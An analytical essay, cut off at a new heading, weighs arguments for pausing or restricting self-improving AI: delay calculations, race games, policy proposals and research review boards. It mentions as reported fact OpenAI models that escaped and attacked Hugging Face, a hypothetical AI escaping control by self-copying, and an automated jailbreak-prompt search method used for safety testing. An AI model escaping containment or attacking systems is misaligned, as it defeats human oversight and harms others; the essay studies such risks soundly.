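About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

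A simple calculation shows how much safety a year's delay would have to buy. Suppose that superintelligence would end ordinary deaths as soon as it was launched, but that a launch today had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Of every 1,000 people now alive, 900 could expect to survive a launch today. If the launch waited a year, about 7.6 of the 1,000 would die in the meantime, and the remaining 992.4 would face the risk p as it stood by then. The two choices are equal when

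992.4 × (1 − p) = 900

which gives p = 9.3 per cent. Waiting saves lives if the year's safety work cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

Other assumptions give other break-even points, again starting from a 10 per cent risk:

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify the year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.69 |
| Superintelligence prevents only half of ordinary deaths | 0.34 |
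| The restriction halves the speed of progress instead of stopping it | 0.34 |
| Ten future people count for every person now alive | 0.06 |
| Each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during the year | 2.3 |

The third row is particularly relevant to self-improvement. If a restriction only undid the doubling in speed that METR estimates at Anthropic, each year of restriction would delay progress by about six months.

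The last row uses the death rate from Bostrom's models. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and a constant chance of dying, so one person in 40 dies each year. The actual figure is less than one in 100, because most people alive are not old. Over a delay of a few years, his simplification makes waiting look about three times as deadly as it is. The gap narrows over decades, as people now alive grow older.

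The starting risk matters more than any of these. If it is 10 per cent, safety work has to remove about 7 per cent of that risk in a year to justify the wait, compared with about three quarters if the starting risk is 1 per cent. Two people who agree on the value of every life can therefore disagree about a delay because one of them thinks the technology is safer.

Many of Bostrom's assumptions favour speed. In his simplest model, superintelligence would give people the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, and with it a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With x as the risk that everyone dies, an immediate launch raises life expectancy if

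(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or in other words if x is below 97 per cent. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's remaining 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The model also compares launching now with never launching, although many proposals would only postpone the launch.

His later models allow for waiting. In these models, it is usually best to launch at once when the starting risk is low. At higher risks the best delay is typically a few years, unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year makes the best launch date later, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Giving each additional year of a very long life less weight than the one before also makes the best date later.

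Bostrom counts only people alive now. He notes that in earlier work, which counted future generations, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few per cent, and that selfish actors would rationally accept higher ones.

His averages also obscure a conflict over consent, which he acknowledges. An old or very ill person may gain from an early launch that a healthy child would do better to postpone. Age does not determine everyone's view, though. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

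In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before using it widely. Researchers could test the actual system during the pause, and he expects them to make fast progress on safety at first. This plan assumes that the finished system stays safely in the laboratory while people study it, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released when they escaped.

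In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply any policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. For instance, if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could jump ahead when the pause ended. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion still expected people to cite it as general support for going faster.

### Clune's reasons for building it

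The AI researcher Jeff Clune recently co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence to work on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers. But he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance, and he thinks the benefits will probably outweigh the harm. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that people who care about safety should therefore be among those building it.

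His other reason is that self-improving methods can make AI safer. One of his examples is Rainbow Teaming, an automatic search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The method keeps a grid of such prompts, sorted by type of harm and style of attack. One model rewrites a prompt, another judges whether the new version works better than the one already in its square of the grid, and the better one stays. Developers can then train the model under test to resist the attacks.

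Clune's judgement about the benefits doesn't show that anyone should hurry. Superintelligence could be worth its risks today and still be worth more after two years of safety work. To justify speed, he would need to show that the extra safety was not worth the wait, but he doesn't estimate how much safety the delay would add or how much would be lost by waiting.

Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, a new company can affect when the technology arrives, and another competitor gives the existing ones a reason to hurry. A careful newcomer helps only if others copy its safety methods or it replaces a less careful company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic, a company at the front of the field, as saying that slowing the technology would likely be a good thing if anyone could do so effectively.

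Rainbow Teaming is his most concrete example. But it searches for better test prompts and does not build a more capable successor, so a ban on autonomous self-improvement could exempt it.

### Objections to broad limits and to a ban

Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that no amount of progress is worth giving up practical human control over AI companies, and he supports laws to protect that control. But he objects to limits on assisted self-improvement. He compares the fear of recursive self-improvement to the climate movement, which in his view began by opposing carbon emissions and came to treat energy use in general as a disease. Developers have used AI to improve AI for years, so a broad limit would restrict ordinary practice.

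He adds that most of the dangerous abilities are dual-use. An AI system good at designing chemicals, for example, might also find new materials. Instead of a ban, he supports placing outside evaluators in the largest companies, along with incident disclosure, strong security and audits.

A ban on every use of AI in AI research would indeed be far too broad, since it would cover a tool that finishes a programmer's line of code. Ball's comparisons with iron and railways are less convincing. Iron tools helped smiths make more iron but did not suggest better ways of making it, whereas AI systems already propose and run experiments. Ball also says assisted self-improvement could bring faster progress over the next year or so than ever before and make the top systems considerably riskier. His measures would help outsiders see this happening, but none would directly slow it. Someone who accepts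 his forecast could reasonably want a limit on speed too.

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called the bill a profound mistake. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wanted safety research to continue while more capable systems are developed, and warned that China would not stop.

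Castro compares the benefits of present systems with the risks of future ones, but a ban on future systems would let people keep the benefits they already have. The medical breakthroughs it might prevent are predictions, like the catastrophes, so a fair comparison would discount both.

The bill's wording gives ITIF a better argument. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than the word's usual meaning. Some people would say the leading models already meet it. If they do, the ban would take away benefits people have today.

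### Whether safety research needs capable systems

Ball argues that safety work would become much harder, perhaps impossible, without increasingly capable AI. Part of this is clearly true. Researchers cannot use a weak model to study a fault that only strong models have. For example, a much weaker model could not have escaped as OpenAI's did. Capable models can also do some of the research, as Anthropic's did in the project that Fist and Khan describe.

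But researchers can study a capable model without building a stronger one every few months. In Bostrom's model, safety progress is rapid while developers hold back a finished system and examine it. Companies could also use the models they already have to monitor agents, strengthen security and test other models. The need for capable systems is therefore a good reason to let safety researchers keep using them, but a much weaker reason to train their successors quickly.

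Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the first model. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method as a way to make AI do what people want. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained in this way, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method then helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which attracted money for building larger models. An official who had exempted the method as safety research would also have exempted one of the most commercially important advances in AI.

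A rule that exempts any project with a safety purpose would therefore be easy to get around. Regulators could instead restrict how a company uses the results. For example, they might let researchers study a current model freely but limit what they carry over into training the next one. Inspectors would struggle to enforce this, because researchers can't forget what they have learned when they move to another project.

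But the overlap is incomplete. Protecting a model's weights from theft adds almost nothing to what the model can do, and a larger training run does little by itself to keep a model under control. A regulator could classify both kinds of work fairly easily, but would have to judge methods like human feedback case by case.

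## Whether one country or company can stop while others continue

ITIF's warning that China would not stop is one form of a common objection to restricting AI research. A limit binds only the developers who accept it or whom a government can compel. If those are the careful developers, less careful ones take the lead and build the dangerous system anyway.

The objection holds only if the other developers can continue without the ones who stopped, and would take less care than them. Being first must also matter a great deal, since otherwise a country or company would lose little by giving up the lead.

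One argument is that a company that stops alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals while the research continues elsewhere. Clune relies on this when he argues that careful people should be among the builders. But a national law would bind every company in the country at once, so the argument is also a reason to want a law.

A national law can't bind a rival in another country, which counts against passing one. Its supporters need an agreement with the other country, a way to slow that country down (American controls on chip exports are an attempt at this), or evidence that stopping alone is still worthwhile.

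### A game with invented payoffs

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to build or stop. The payoffs are invented. If both stop, each gets 4. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 5. But whenever anyone builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which costs each of them 20 in place of any gain. On average, A can then expect:

| | B stops | B builds |
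|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4 | −20p |
| A builds | 10 − 30p | 5 − 25p |

If B stops, A does better by stopping too when 4 is more than 10 − 30p, or when p is above 0.2. If B builds, A does better by building when 5 − 25p is more than −20p, which is true for any p below 1. B's building has already created a risk that A can't remove by stopping, but A can still share the gains by building.

Mutual building is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. When p is above 0.2, mutual stopping is also an equilibrium.

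When p is below 0.04, both developers do better if both build than if both stop. Between 0.04 and 0.2, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer that nobody built, but each gains by building, regardless of what the other does. A promise to stop is therefore unreliable, because each side would want to break it. Above 0.2, A wants to stop if B will and builds only because it fears that B won't, so the difficulty is assuring each developer that the other will stop.

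How much assurance A needs depends on the risk. A should stop if it thinks the chance that B will stop is higher than 5(1 − p) / (25p − 1):

| Probability of catastrophe | How likely B must be to stop |
|---|---|
| 0.21 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 22% |

Each developer also acts on its own estimate of p. If A puts it at 0.3 and B puts it at 0.1, B will build regardless of what A does, and A will build too because it knows this. Inspecting B's laboratories would not help until the two agreed about the danger.

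The figure of 0.2 comes from the invented payoffs, and the range is different in other games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which always playing safe and always playing unsafe are both equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 52 and 92 per cent.

### Whether two projects are riskier than one

Conitzer analyses the decision to start RSI in a similar way. A player who starts it gains 1, and each process does expected damage r to both players. A rival's process affects a player only through this damage.

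He first assumes that the risks add up, so two processes do damage of 2r. If r is 3/4, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up at −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. If r is 1/4, both are better off if they both start. If r is 3/2, starting RSI hurts the player who does it, so each should hold back even if the other goes ahead.

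Then he supposes that the total risk is the same whether one player goes ahead or both do, for instance because either every such process would end humanity or none would. When r is 3/2, both players holding back is an equilibrium, but so is both going ahead. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

Conitzer prefers the analogy of two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Either would give up candles if living alone, but if one lights them anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks habit could put tenants in this position if they had always burned tiny candles and the shops suddenly sold only large ones. AI developers may similarly expect each other to push ahead because they always have.

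He suspects the truth lies between his two cases. If a second process added half as much damage as the first, both sides holding back would become an equilibrium at r = 1, and both sides building would remain one until r reached 2.

The worked game is just as sensitive to this, because it assumes that two projects are no riskier than one. If each project carried its own independent risk p, mutual building would no longer be an equilibrium above p = 0.2, the same value at which mutual stopping becomes one. Above that value, each side does better by stopping whatever the other does, so there is no assurance problem.

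The strength of the argument that "they will build it anyway" depends on the kind of danger. It is fairly strong if the danger is a flaw in a method that everyone uses, because the first project to use it exposes everyone. It is much weaker if the danger is that a particular company fails to contain its models, as OpenAI did in July, since a second company adds a second chance of such a failure.

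Conitzer treats the choice as pressing a button, which he admits is a simplification. Companies move gradually from assisted towards autonomous self-improvement, and their rivals can't easily tell whether they have crossed over. He suggests that a clearly defined red line could make this a yes-or-no decision.

### How much care racing teams take

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which no team can stop. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses only how careful to be, by setting a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which ends the race. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

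Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce care. A higher μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

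| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about their own capabilities and those of their rivals. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

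The model also counts against the race objection. If one of five hostile and ignorant teams drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 50 per cent, because the other four have less reason to hurry. But this result depends on all the teams being alike, whereas the objection is about the most careful team leaving. Even in the model, extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot.

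### When a state would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In the model, two states each race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A pausing state is slower but safe. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. When technological uncertainty, σ, is low, a state with even a small lead is almost certain to win.

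For two equally matched states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds:

| W | σ | Mutual pause is stable if C exceeds | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the states face the same assurance problem as in the worked game, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. A pause is easier when the prize for the winner is smaller or when there is more doubt about the technology.

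The race objection fits the model better when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the values in the first row stay the same, but one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a laggard can make up by racing while the leader pauses. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to race. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Above 3.6, both states pause, and the leader doesn't need to trust the laggard.

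These results depend heavily on how the model defines a moratorium. If both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, but does so safely. That state will probably be the leader, so the leader gives up little by pausing. If a mutual pause gave both states nothing, as a permanent ban might, the 1.6 in the first row would become 5.7.

The paper argues that governments increasingly see C as high. Its evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, which is weak support for a claim about what states want now. President Trump revoked one of the paper's examples, Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Only one item, the declaration that 28 countries including China signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, bears directly on how Beijing sees the risk.

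### Companies that can watch each other

In the models so far, each side decides once, but real companies can speed up or slow down in response to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety work advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

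The companies race if the risk of disaster from racing is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can "pace" instead, meaning that the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Over a middle range of risk, either can happen. If the companies start level with each other and with safety, both do better by pacing when the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds the profit growth they give up. For example, if profits would grow by 8 per cent a year with racing and 4 per cent with pacing, pacing is better for both once the risk exceeds about 4 per cent a year.

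The companies in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

Pacing gets harder if companies keep new capabilities hidden until release, because a company that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information increases danger, but the teams in their model could use information only to judge how much safety to give up. Companies that are pacing each other can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, which is closer to the situation an agreement would try to create. Unreleased models, like those METR saw at Anthropic, are therefore an obstacle to an agreement.

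In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier", and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

### How much time a halt could buy

A country that stops alone can delay progress at the frontier only until someone else catches up. Since 2023, the United States has produced every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

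The results are similar for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. The average difference in score was eight points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, so this difference is nearly seven months of progress.

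In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open models with that of earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. The gap in 2025 was six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

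In July, a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Some measures show almost no gap. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the American lead has "effectively closed". Stanford HAI (2026) reports that human voters rated Anthropic's best model at 1,503 and Alibaba's at 1,449. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would choose Anthropic's answer about 58 per cent of the time. But people judging everyday answers may not notice the differences that matter in AI research, so the other measures are probably better guides here.

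If every American company stopped and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the frontier would not advance for perhaps four to seven months. If only one company stopped, the delay would be much shorter. In Epoch AI's data for April 2026, OpenAI's best model led Anthropic's by about three points, or less than three months of progress, and the margins of error overlap.

The delay could be longer than these figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. Chinese developers may also depend on American models. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of "distilling" an Anthropic model, which means training on its outputs. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, they would slow down once there were no new American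 models to copy. However, the narrowing gap in hacking ability suggests that the delay could be shorter.

A pause of a few months would still be useful. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a six-month pause would leave time for two such studies. A leader could also pause for less time than its lead and still be ahead when it resumed. But if it waits until a more careless rival has overtaken it, the delay may do harm. In the earlier calculation about deaths from delay, a six-month pause had to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.34 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the new leader's system carried a risk of catastrophe one percentage point higher, the pause would not meet that threshold.

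Compounding would make a lead more valuable. In the simple model with r = 2, a rival seven months behind after the first doubling has about two thirds of the leader's capability. After the fifth doubling, a rival still seven months behind has about a quarter. The race objection is therefore stronger for self-improving AI than for AI that progresses steadily, at least if the leader can use its advantage before the rival catches up.

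### Washington and Beijing

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, argued in 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Wu's plan is good evidence that Chinese companies would not stop just because American ones did, but it is little evidence of whether the Chinese government would make them stop as part of an agreement.

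Others think an agreement is possible. Conitzer says countries should be able to coordinate on the safer course, and more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. The most ambitious proposals are for a treaty with inspections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

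In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue.

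Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the new AI dialogue between the US and China in November. He said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

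Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no written statement that included this. VOA also reported that Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but said people had to watch it carefully.

None of these commitments would slow either country's research. Shared testing could still help the two governments reach similar estimates of the danger, and in the worked game assurance is useful only after they do. The incident channel would help less, because it relies on each government to report its own accidents and would not reveal a training run that a government wanted to hide.

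## Review boards for AI research in universities

A government can limit research in its own universities without a treaty. In the United States, some kinds of experiment have for decades needed a committee's approval before they start, and several authors have proposed similar committees for AI. They usually model these on the boards that review experiments on people and those that review work with engineered genetic material.

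### How review works in medicine and biology

An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects. Under a federal regulation called the Common Rule, the researcher submits a protocol that explains the study's purpose, how the team will choose participants, what it will do to them, and how it will obtain their consent and protect their data. The board has at least five members, including someone from outside the institution, and members with a conflict of interest must stand aside. The board checks that the risks to participants are as low as possible and reasonable in relation to the benefits. It can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it, and university officials can't overrule a refusal.

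A researcher who skips this review may face a misconduct charge, and journals may reject or retract the work, according to Jordan's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019). Federal regulators can also suspend a university's permission to do federally funded research on people. They suspended Johns Hopkins University's permission in 2001 after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, and most of its federally funded human research stopped for several days.

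Institutional biosafety committees grew out of the 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) require each committee to have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The researcher describes the organisms, the genes and the containment, and more dangerous work needs more review. As Jordan explains, making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to fight it requires approval from both the committee and the NIH director. For some low-risk genetic changes to rodents, the researcher only has to notify the committee when the work starts, and buying such rodents is exempt.

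An institution that takes NIH funding for recombinant DNA research has to apply the NIH guidelines to all its recombinant DNA work, including privately funded projects. The NIH can withdraw this funding if the institution breaks the guidelines.

### Why most AI research needs no approval

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person researchers study by interacting with them or using their identifiable private information. Experiments on a training program usually involve no such person, so the boards that review human-subjects research usually have no role. Biosafety committees have no role either, unless someone plans to make an organism the software designed.

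Even when an AI project has human subjects, the board must ignore most of what worries people about AI. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes the rule, under which boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If volunteers rated the work of a self-improving agent, the board would consider the risks to the volunteers but not what the agent might later do to anyone else.

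This limit makes sense because a board free to consider every long-range effect could rule out almost any research, as could Weizenbaum's test of side effects. But the limit also means that AI review would need a new mandate, since adding a few computer scientists to existing boards would change very little.

### Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal

In 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed review boards for AI research modelled on those in medicine. They worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can solve problems of every kind, which they expected to be capable of recursive self-improvement. A team of AI experts with training in ethics would read each proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as a program that sorts mail or checks spelling, or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects could go ahead. For the others,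 the board could respond with anything from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. It would encourage safety research unless the risks were out of proportion to the benefits.

Yampolskiy and Fox claim that research into AGI "without careful safety design in advance, is unethical". They compare such research to experiments on people and animals, which the law restricts because the subjects may suffer. An AGI project, they argue, could harm everyone. A system modelled on the human mind might also be able to suffer, which would make some experiments on it wrong too.

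The analogy is a good argument for requiring precautions, but a board can't use it to decide how much safety design is enough. Yampolskiy and Fox describe the goal as a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement, ideally with a proof that each new version is safe. They concede that nobody can yet produce such a proof. One obstacle may be Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness. A board that insisted on a proof would have to refuse every AGI project, and Yampolskiy and Fox propose no lower standard.

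Boards would also have difficulty sorting the proposals. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer in a paper about machine translation. A board would have had good reason to classify that work as narrow, yet most of today's large language models are based on the transformer.

Critics raised the race objection that review boards slow down only the researchers who comply. In universities, these would mostly be people who publish their work, so any delay would favour those who work in secret. But if university teams are far behind the companies, a delay of a few weeks makes little difference to who develops self-improving AI first.

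Critics also asked who would ensure that the members of such a powerful board were trustworthy. Human-subjects boards have rules on conflicts of interest and outside members, which partly answer the question. These rules would be harder to apply to a board for AI research, because many of the people best able to judge a project on self-improving AI work on rival projects or for companies with a stake in the result.

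Yampolskiy and Fox point out that human-subjects boards have regulated experiments despite limited formal powers, and that biologists have largely kept to the safety rules they drew up at the Asilomar conference in 1975. This is encouraging, but a biologist who wants to work with dangerous organisms needs a specialised laboratory, usually at an institution with a committee, whereas a programmer can rent computers without joining such an institution.

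Yampolskiy returned to the proposal in his 2015 survey with Kaj Sotala, which also describes two stronger versions. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid any project it found to pose an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty under which states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research once an expert body found a "reasonable level of concern".

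In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy generally support regulation, largely because they think an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes, but they say the most effective form of regulation remains unclear. They acknowledge that there is no clear line between narrow AI and AGI. They also note that a board could use its power to put safety research ahead of capability research, but that people disagree about which kinds of progress to slow. Early work on AGI might be dangerous because nobody knows which designs are safe, or it might be useful because primitive tools keep progress gradual.

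Their most serious doubt about a university board is that researchers who see the rules as an annoyance may follow only the letter of them. A board learns about a project mainly from what the applicant writes, so it depends heavily on applicants who take the danger seriously. Even with willing applicants, a board would do little about an arms race between companies or states.

### A committee modelled on biosafety

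Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, complained that people kept calling for AI review boards without designing one. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published her design in 2019. She borrowed most of it from biosafety committees, because they also deal with research whose dangers are very uncertain.

Each institution would set up a committee of at least seven people with expertise in AI, including one from the local community. As AI became more capable, one member would speak on behalf of the AI, much as veterinarians on animal research committees do for the animals. The committee would register with a government agency, and a named official at the institution would be responsible for it.

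A researcher would submit a form describing the team, the system, its expected risks and benefits, where it would run, its network access and security, and any ties to industry. The form would also cover plans for sharing the results and any dual-use or export problems.

Next, the committee would put the project into one of four risk groups. Group 1 projects, such as a game that adjusts to its player, pose no threat to people's welfare or ability to make decisions. Group 2 projects could do limited harm if nobody took timely precautions, as when autocorrect makes people worse at grammar. Group 3 projects could interfere significantly with people's decisions, welfare or sense of self. Group 4 projects could do irreparable harm, and countermeasures are still a long way off. Jordan's example is a superintelligent system that could escape human control if allowed to copy itself. A parallel scale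 for autonomous machines runs from robot vacuum cleaners to fully autonomous humanoid robots.

The risk group and the setting would together determine who reviews the project:

| Review | Example |
|---|---|
| None | A classroom demonstration on an isolated system |
| Notice to the local committee | Taking apart an existing system to see how it works |
| Local approval | A first test of a group 2 system, with no direct contact with people |
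| Local approval and federal advice | A trial of a self-correcting program with monitored volunteers |
| Local and federal review | A group 4 system, or releasing any system without reliable off switches |

The federal committee would need authority from Congress. A public register would list the projects, as clinical trial registers do. Committees would judge the risk of particular projects and would not debate the value of AI research in general.

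This design is more practical than having a board of experts study every proposal, because most projects would need little or no review. However, biologists can assign a microbe to a risk group because they know how infectious it is and whether a vaccine exists, but a committee has no such facts about a model that nobody has trained yet. The scale also focuses on harm to the people who use or encounter a system. An agent that was harmless to its users but very good at AI research would fit none of the groups well, unless it was already dangerous enough for group 4.

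Jordan acknowledges that such committees can become bureaucratic, that powerful interests can capture them, and that the number of AI projects might overwhelm a single federal body.

### Stanford's review

Stanford started a review board for AI research, the Ethics and Society Review, in 2020. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the board's first year. The board works with a university institute that funds AI research, and researchers can't receive the institute's money until they have completed the review.

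Applicants submit a grant proposal and a statement of the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The statement also explains how they will change the project's design to reduce those risks. The institute first judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to a panel of professors from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and history. At least two panellists read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond before it makes a recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision.

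The requirement to propose changes came after a false start. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the teams behind all six large proposals and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. The team behind an AI tutor, for example, promised to design it on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. The panel also warned that a tutor trained to keep students engaged might concentrate on those least likely to drop out, so the team agreed to consult experts on educational equity.

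Another team wanted to build a system to detect stress in people at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. Its first statement contained no specific safeguards. After a discussion with the panel, the researchers committed to explaining the system's privacy protections in every paper they published about it.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. All 23 were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The 58 per cent figure is imprecise because so few people replied, and Stanford University gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent. Some researchers also said they had applied partly because of the review, so the group may have been unusually favourable to it.

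Even so, the results partly answer Sotala and Yampolskiy's worry about resentful researchers. People seem willing to accept review when it comes with a grant and usually ends in advice. Their reaction to a panel that often refused projects is harder to predict, since this one never refused any. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the inclusion of people whom the work would affect, dual use and unrepresentative data, rather than the danger that a system might escape human control.

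University review boards have the advantage of reviewing research before it begins. AI conferences also review ethics, but only after the research is finished, when they can keep a result out of their proceedings but can't prevent the experiment. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others on conditions.

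### Dual-use biology after the 2025 order

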